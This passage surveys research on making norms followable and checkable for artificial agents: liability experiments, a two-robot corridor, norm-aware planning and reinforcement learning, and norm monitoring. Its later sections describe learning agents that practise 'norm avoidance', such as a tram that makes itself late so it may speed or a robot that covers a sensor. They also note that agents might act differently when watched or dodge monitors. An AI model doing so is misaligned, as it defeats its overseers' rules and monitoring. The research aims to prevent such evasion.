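The garage owner pays for the service because leaks are expensive. If the government replaced the ban with a tax of 100 per leak, she would still pay for the service, so it is unclear whether the ban itself ever guided her.

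Gardner discusses an argument by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who objected to strict criminal liability. Hart thought that law should guide people's choices by giving them reasons to obey, and that it was inadequate to describe law as merely goading them into desired behaviour. He listed three advantages of punishing people only when they are at fault. People can better predict when they will be punished, their own choices help determine whether they are, and any punishment they receive is in exchange for some satisfaction they got from breaking the law.

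Under strict liability, the garage owner partly has the first two advantages, since she knows the odds and can improve them. She lacks the third, because if her well-serviced tank leaks, she pays 100 for a leak that brought her no benefit, although she did benefit from having the tank.

The ban and its penalty guide her in the broad sense in which a speed limit guides a driver who obeys it to avoid a fine. She has to know that she will be penalised for leaks to see why the service is worth buying. The restaurant's customers, by contrast, respond only to the price on the menu and may never have heard of the liability rule, so the rule changes their behaviour without guiding them.

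The ban and the tax can also have different effects if the owner cares about obeying the law. Suppose the penalty is only 40, so the service saves her 2.4 and costs 3. If avoiding a violation is worth more than 10 to her, apart from the penalty, she will still pay for the service. She might also pay for it because she cares about her neighbour's well, whether or not the law forbids leaks. To find out which motive matters, researchers have to vary the law and the penalty separately.

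Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, ran an experiment in which participants chose between actions that benefited them but might cause losses to others. Some participants faced no law, some faced strict liability, and others faced a negligence rule that made them pay only if their action did more harm than good overall. Enforcement was either perfect or so weak that the expected penalty was too small to deter anyone interested only in money.

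An earlier version of *Laws and Norms* concluded that liability rules strengthen pro-social behaviour and suggested that strict liability does so more than negligence. According to the published version's abstract, participants behaved as if they were weighing their own gains, after any liability, against others' uncompensated losses. If so, what they had to pay and the harm to others could explain their behaviour, without any separate effect from the rule's legal label.

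Strict liability did less well in other experiments. Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter found in 1990 that participants took different amounts of care under strict liability and negligence, although economic theory predicted the same amount. Negligence worked better when the experimenters set the standard of due care at the efficient level. One possible reason is that people know how careful to be under such a standard, while under strict liability they have to work it out. But the experiment had no real victims, so it could not measure how much participants cared about harming others.

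In theory, penalties should also work less well on people who cannot pay them. A garage owner with 40 to lose would treat a penalty of 100 as a penalty of 40, and would skip the service. Yet *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* reports that Angelova and colleagues, who compared strict liability, negligence and no liability in 2014, found no effect of insolvency. Their participants may have cared about more than money, unlike the garage owner in the model.

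*Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants played firms whose activities might cause a technological disaster and could invest in making one less likely. With limited liability, they invested a lot on average when they knew the probabilities, but less when the probabilities were ambiguous. A penalty for an outcome an agent cannot fully control may therefore change its behaviour, but less so when the agent has only a vague idea of the risk.

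## How can a rule about outcomes be rewritten so that agents can follow it?

Penalties work on agents that can connect being penalized with something they could do differently. For a simple robot, the designer has to make that connection in advance and write it as a rule.

One example is the norm that two robots must not collide in a corridor. A blue robot carries parts through the corridor from a workshop to a store, and a yellow robot carries other parts the opposite way. Both return by a longer route outside. The corridor is too narrow for them to pass each other, and it bends, so neither robot can see from one end to the other.

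Suppose a crossing takes one minute, the robots set off only on the minute, and each makes 48 trips in an eight-hour day. Each robot then enters in one minute out of ten, and the two collide if they enter in the same minute. If they ignore each other, this happens 4.8 times a day on average. The norm against collisions does not help the blue robot choose when to go, because whether a trip complies depends on what the yellow robot does in that minute.

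### Five rules for one corridor

The most cautious rule forbids any act that could lead to a collision. Taken literally, it keeps both robots out of the corridor permanently. But entering is dangerous only because the other robot may enter too, so the designer can let the blue robot enter only in even minutes and the yellow robot only in odd ones. Like other social laws, this rule makes each robot's movements predictable. The robots need only a clock, but each cannot enter during half the day's minutes, even when the other is idle. The rule prevents all collisions if both robots obey it and their clocks agree. But if the blue robot's clock is off by a minute, both robots are limited to the same 240 minutes and collide 9.6 times a day, twice as often as with no rule.

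A designer can also attach the duty to a signal. Suppose a sensor at the yellow robot's entrance switches on a lamp at the blue robot's entrance whenever the yellow robot is about to go in. The blue robot must stay out while the lamp is on, so it loses one minute in ten, and the yellow robot can enter at any time. If the sensor misses the yellow robot one time in twenty, the robots still collide about every four days. Each collision violates the system norm even though both robots have obeyed their own norms.

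The designer could also cap the probability of a collision. Suppose the yellow robot enters in 18 per cent of minutes in the morning and 2 per cent in the afternoon. If the blue robot may enter only when the chance of a collision is below 5 per cent, it has to make all its trips in the afternoon. A morning trip then violates the norm even if nothing happens, and an afternoon trip complies even if it ends in a crash, so the norm satisfies Sergot's "absence of moral luck" condition. But the blue robot needs a reliable estimate of how often the yellow robot enters, and small risks add up over many trips. With 48 afternoon trips, the chance of at least one collision during the day is 62 per cent. To keep the daily chance below 5 per cent, the designer could allow only two trips.

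The designer can improve what the robots know instead of changing the norm. A camera covering both ends of the corridor may show the blue robot that the yellow robot is waiting, but not whether it is about to enter. A radio message can provide that information. Suppose the yellow robot answers "clear" when the blue robot asks, but only if it will stay out for the next minute. A blue robot that can plan could then follow the original norm against collisions, while a simpler one would need a rule about the message.

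The wording of that rule determines what happens when a message gets lost. If the blue robot may enter only after hearing "clear", a lost message delays it by a minute. If it may enter unless the yellow robot objects, and one objection in a hundred gets lost, the robots collide about every 20 days.

Finally, the designer can prescribe what to do after a collision, for example that the blue robot must back out and let the yellow robot through. This resembles Sergot's recovery rule for the two rooms. The robots need only a bump sensor, and the rule doesn't restrict their movement before a collision, but it prevents none of the 4.8 collisions a day. Logicians call a duty that applies because of a violation a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum's *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning* gives an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot: a holiday cottage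 must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white.

| Rule for the blue robot | What it must perceive | Freedom it loses | Collisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter only in even minutes | the time | half of all minutes | 0 |
| Stay out while the lamp is on | the lamp | one minute in ten | about 0.3 |
| Enter only if the risk is below 5% | the time, and how often the yellow robot enters | every morning | about 1 |
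| Enter only after hearing "clear" | a radio message | minutes without a "clear" | 0 |
| Back out after a collision | the bump | none before a collision | 4.8 |

A designer can combine these rules. If the robots had both the lamp and the duty to back out, they would rarely collide and would have a rule to follow when they did.

### Rules that bind only when possible

Scott Harmon, Scott DeLoach and Robby distinguish laws from guidance policies. A system must always follow laws, but it may suspend a guidance policy only when it could not otherwise continue towards its goal.

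For example, suppose the blue robot must use the outside route in the mornings, and one morning a delivery van is blocking it. The parts do not arrive if the rule is a law, but if it is a guidance policy, the robot may use the corridor instead. The rule "Enter only after hearing 'clear'" should be a law, since an exception could cause a crash.

If Sergot's recovery rule were a guidance policy, it would stop applying when *m2* blocked *f1* at the narrow door, and *f1* would violate nothing. This fits "ought implies can" better, but a designer who counts only violations would no longer notice how often the rule fails.

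A policy that applies only when compliance is possible also requires somebody to judge whether it is possible. The blue robot has to tell a blocked route from a slow one. It may also be able to make compliance impossible, for example by leaving a trolley in the way.

### Planning for norms that nobody can guarantee

Gasparini and colleagues use a planning program to rewrite the rule. The designer specifies which outcomes are bad and how bad they are, and the program works out what each agent should do given what that agent observes.

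In their example, a drone, a helicopter and sometimes a patrol boat protect a harbour. The drone should always watch a restricted area, and if it does not, the helicopter must. If they detect an unauthorised boat, at least one agent must intercept it, and if none does, they must report it to headquarters. The drone should also keep its location secret, but intercepting a boat reveals it. The worst failure is to neither intercept the boat nor report it.

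An agent spots an unauthorised boat in its own area with probability 0.15, or 0.75 if it is monitoring the area. An attempt to intercept takes two time steps and succeeds with probability 0.8. The agents therefore cannot guarantee that they will stop, or even notice, every boat.

The drone and the helicopter also face a problem like that of the two drivers on the single-lane road. If the drone intercepts a boat, it certainly reveals its location. If it keeps watching and the helicopter intercepts, there is no problem, but if both keep watching, the boat may get through. The duty that "at least one agent" must intercept does not specify which one.

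Gasparini and colleagues model the problem as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, in which several agents share a goal, each sees only part of the situation, and their actions have uncertain results. The program computes a separate policy for each agent, which can depend only on what that agent has done and observed. A policy may also tell the agent to choose at random between actions, with given probabilities. The policies are uniform rules in a broad sense, since an agent has the same instructions whenever it has done and observed the same things.

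The program also needs to compare plans that break different norms. An obvious method is to give each violation a penalty and add the penalties up, but Gasparini and colleagues object that several minor violations could then outweigh a grave one. They rank states by how badly they violate the norms, with 1 as the best rank, and compare three courses of events:

| Ranks of the states visited | Total | Place by total | Place by severity |
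|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 1 | 8 | best | worst |
| 4, 4, 1 | 9 | middle | middle |
| 4, 3, 3 | 10 | worst | best |

When the program goes by severity, it first avoids states of rank 6, then those of rank 5, and so on. This matches how people often think about grave offences, but it can be as restrictive as a ban on any act that could lead to harm. If collisions in the corridor were ranked as worse than lateness, the blue robot would give up every delivery to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. A designer who accepts some risk for the sake of the deliveries has to weigh that risk against their value.

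Gasparini and colleagues tested the program on three versions of the harbour, each lasting 20 time steps. Its policies did far better than random ones in all three. In the hardest version, with three agents and three unauthorised boats, new shortcuts reduced the planning time from about 127 minutes to 54 without a significant loss of quality. But there is no guarantee that the program's policies are close to the best possible.

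### Learning to comply

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns which actions lead to more reward. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, studied how such an agent can learn to follow norms while playing a small version of the game Pac-Man.

Pac-Man scores points by clearing a maze of food while avoiding a ghost that moves at random. After eating a special pellet, he can eat the ghost for 200 extra points. Neufeld gave him the abstract norm "be benevolent" and a chain of definitions. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, a blue ghost counts as a person, and moving onto the square of a frightened ghost counts as eating it. These definitions turn a vague standard into a rule about moves, because a theorem prover can use them to work out from the positions on the board whether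 a move violates the norm.

Neufeld used the theorem prover in two ways. As a filter, it removes forbidden moves from Pac-Man's options during the game. In training, it imposes a penalty whenever he makes a forbidden move, so that he learns to avoid such moves in advance. After 9,000 training games, he played 1,000 test games under each arrangement:

| Penalty in training? | Filter during play? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
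|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter by itself prevented the violations but ruined Pac-Man's play, because the strategy he had learned relied on eating ghosts. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that finds out only at the gate that a road is private. The car has to turn back, although it could have planned a legal route from the start. The penalty teaches the agent to plan ahead, but without the filter Pac-Man still ate about one ghost every seven games.

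With both methods, Pac-Man ate one ghost in 1,000 games. Neufeld describes this as an accident in which Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he ate the special pellet. The rule covers only moves onto the square of a ghost that is already frightened, so it could not prevent this.

The size of the penalty did not affect which policies were most compliant. It mattered to the garage owner because she weighed it against the cost of the service. One of Neufeld's learning methods instead puts compliance first and uses the score only to choose between equally compliant moves. The other method adds compliance and the score together, so the designer has to find a suitable weight for compliance.

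Neufeld's method deals poorly with duties that arise after a violation. Suppose an agent ought to do *a*, and ought to do *b* if it does not do *a*. If it can also do *c*, it receives the same penalty for *b* as for *c*, so it has no incentive to choose *b*. A robot trained this way might learn to avoid collisions but not to back out after one. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) reports that the filter can suggest the lesser evil when every available action violates a norm. After experiments with a wider variety of norms, Neufeld concludes that filtering and learning are both effective but flawed, and work best together.

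### Avoiding a norm instead of complying with it

Agents that learn may also discover exceptions they can exploit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a system in which a learning agent has advisers, each representing a stakeholder such as the user or the police. The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in a given situation, and the agent learns from their verdict.

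While testing the system, Alcaraz found *norm avoidance*, in which an agent technically complies with a norm but defeats its purpose. For example, suppose a driverless tram may break the speed limit only when it is late. It learns to wait at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then to speed. Each decision is permissible by itself. Similarly, suppose Pac-Man may eat a ghost only when he is next to an orange one, so that he can protect himself. He then benefits from seeking out orange ghosts.

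The rewritten rules are especially vulnerable to evasion because they depend on conditions that an agent may be able to influence. The blue robot could avoid the duty to use the outside route by blocking that route. It could also avoid the duty to stop at the lamp by covering the sensor, much as hospital staff could switch off the monitors. It could not evade the norm against collisions this way, because covering the sensor does not prevent a crash.

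Alcaraz allows some uses of an exception. A car may drive on the pavement if something else has blocked the road and there is no other way through. An agent may also create an exception as a side effect of another legitimate task. In one example, a household energy system shares power with its neighbours, and its low consumption then entitles it to buy more from the national grid. Read literally, the formal definition requires both excuses at once, but these examples suggest that either is enough.

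To discourage avoidance, Alcaraz makes the agent separately estimate how its actions will affect violations, its use of exceptions it created itself, and its reward, and consider these estimates in that order. An agent counts as responsible for an exception if another action would have made it less likely. The tram is therefore responsible for being late if it waits at the stop, but not if a fallen tree delays it.

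Alcaraz compared several methods on six small test cases. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of them. The basic method succeeded in four, and a version that also looks for fully compliant routes to the agent's goals succeeded in five. A further version, which excuses exceptions that arise from pursuing another goal, succeeded in all six. These results are preliminary because Alcaraz designed the cases to illustrate the definition, and every action in them has only one possible result. In a less predictable world, it would be harder for the tram to tell whether waiting had made it late. The last two versions also need the designer to label the agent's goals.

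### What the enforcer can see

A rule that an agent can follow may still be hard for others to check. Suppose a supervisor has a camera with a clock at the blue robot's entrance, but the camera does not show the lamp.

| Rule for the blue robot | Can the robot follow it? | Can the supervisor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter only in even minutes | yes | yes |
| Stay out while the lamp is on | yes | no |
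| Do not collide | not reliably | yes, from the dents |
| Do not enter if the yellow robot intends to | no | no |

Checking whether the blue robot obeys a cap on probability requires many trips. One collision does not show that it took too great a risk, but ten in 100 trips would be strong evidence that it did. If every trip had a 5 per cent risk, the robot would have ten or more collisions in 100 trips less than 3 per cent of the time.

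A rule must be checkable to guide an owner who obeys only to avoid penalties, but it need not be if a programmer builds the robot to obey. In the garage example, a penalty above 50 was enough because the inspector found every leak. If he found only half of them, the penalty would have to be above 100.

In 2014, Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan proposed replacing norms that a monitor cannot fully check with approximate ones that it can. For instance, the supervisor of the corridor could replace the lamp rule with the timetable, but the blue robot would then lose half its minutes instead of a tenth.

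Criado and Such (2015) object in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* that a monitor often cannot change the norms, as with laws and contracts, and that more cameras may cost too much. They propose inferring unseen actions from what the monitor sees.

In one example, robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. At the start, *r1* is in office *a*, *r2* in *d* and *r3* in *e*. A camera films *r1* going from *a* to *b*, but nobody sees the other two move. A moment later, a camera films *r3* leaving *a*. So *r3* must have broken the rule by going from *e* to *a* in the first step, when *r1* was still in *a*.

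The monitor can also detect that *r2* broke the rule without ever seeing it. Robots in this example cannot stand still, so *r2* had to leave *d*, and the corridors from *d* lead only to *a* and *e*, which were both occupied. The monitor cannot determine which office *r2* entered, but either move was a violation.

That certainty exists only because *r2* could not comply. In Sergot's terms, its violation was degenerate. Criado and Such point out that their monitor detects violations but does not determine responsibility, and that such cases can help designers find faulty norms.

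The rule against entering an occupied office rewrites a norm against collisions in terms of where the robots are before they move. A robot that can see the next office can follow it without predicting anything. But the rule forbids *r3* to enter *a* even though *r1* is leaving, and it permits two robots to enter the same empty office together and collide.

Criado and Such simulated up to 250 robots moving at random among up to 500 offices. They compared a monitor that uses only its cameras with one that also reconstructs unseen moves:

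| Corridors filmed | Violations detected by cameras only | Violations detected with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

The figures for reconstruction come from a fast approximate method and include cases like *r2*'s, where the monitor knows that a robot broke the rule but not which move broke it. An exhaustive search did about equally well on small versions of this example but takes too long on large ones.

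Their method reports a violation only when the monitor's observations prove that one occurred, which makes prohibitions easier to enforce than duties. A single sighting can prove that a robot did something forbidden, but proving that nobody carried out a required action takes a record of what every agent did. A designer can therefore make a rule easier to check by wording it as a prohibition, for example by forbidding robots to pass a camera without a parcel instead of requiring them to pick one up somewhere out of sight.

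A monitor may also be able to choose whom to watch. *Selective Norm Monitoring* (Criado and Such, 2016) describes a monitor that predicts what each agent could do next and watches those most likely to do something relevant to a norm. Suppose users of a shared file system may not open a file that somebody else has open. One user has not logged in, so she can only log in. Another has a file open and can upload, download or close it, none of which is forbidden. A third can open that same file, open a different one or log out. If the monitor can watch only one user, it should watch the third, because the other two cannot break the rule at the next step.

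In simulations with up to 100 agents, a monitor that could watch one agent in five detected 26 per cent of violations when it chose this way and 13 per cent when it chose at random. When it could watch four in five, the figures were 76 and 52 per cent.

Criado and Such also used a database of more than 2,900 American rules on patient confidentiality. They simulated doctors who received requests for patients' data and decided at random whether to check the law before sending the data. The monitor watched one doctor in five and detected 33 per cent of violations instead of 20 per cent.

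The simulated agents in these studies acted at random and did not try to escape detection. Real doctors, or robots that learn, might behave better when they expect the monitor to watch them, or might find ways to make it less likely to watch them.
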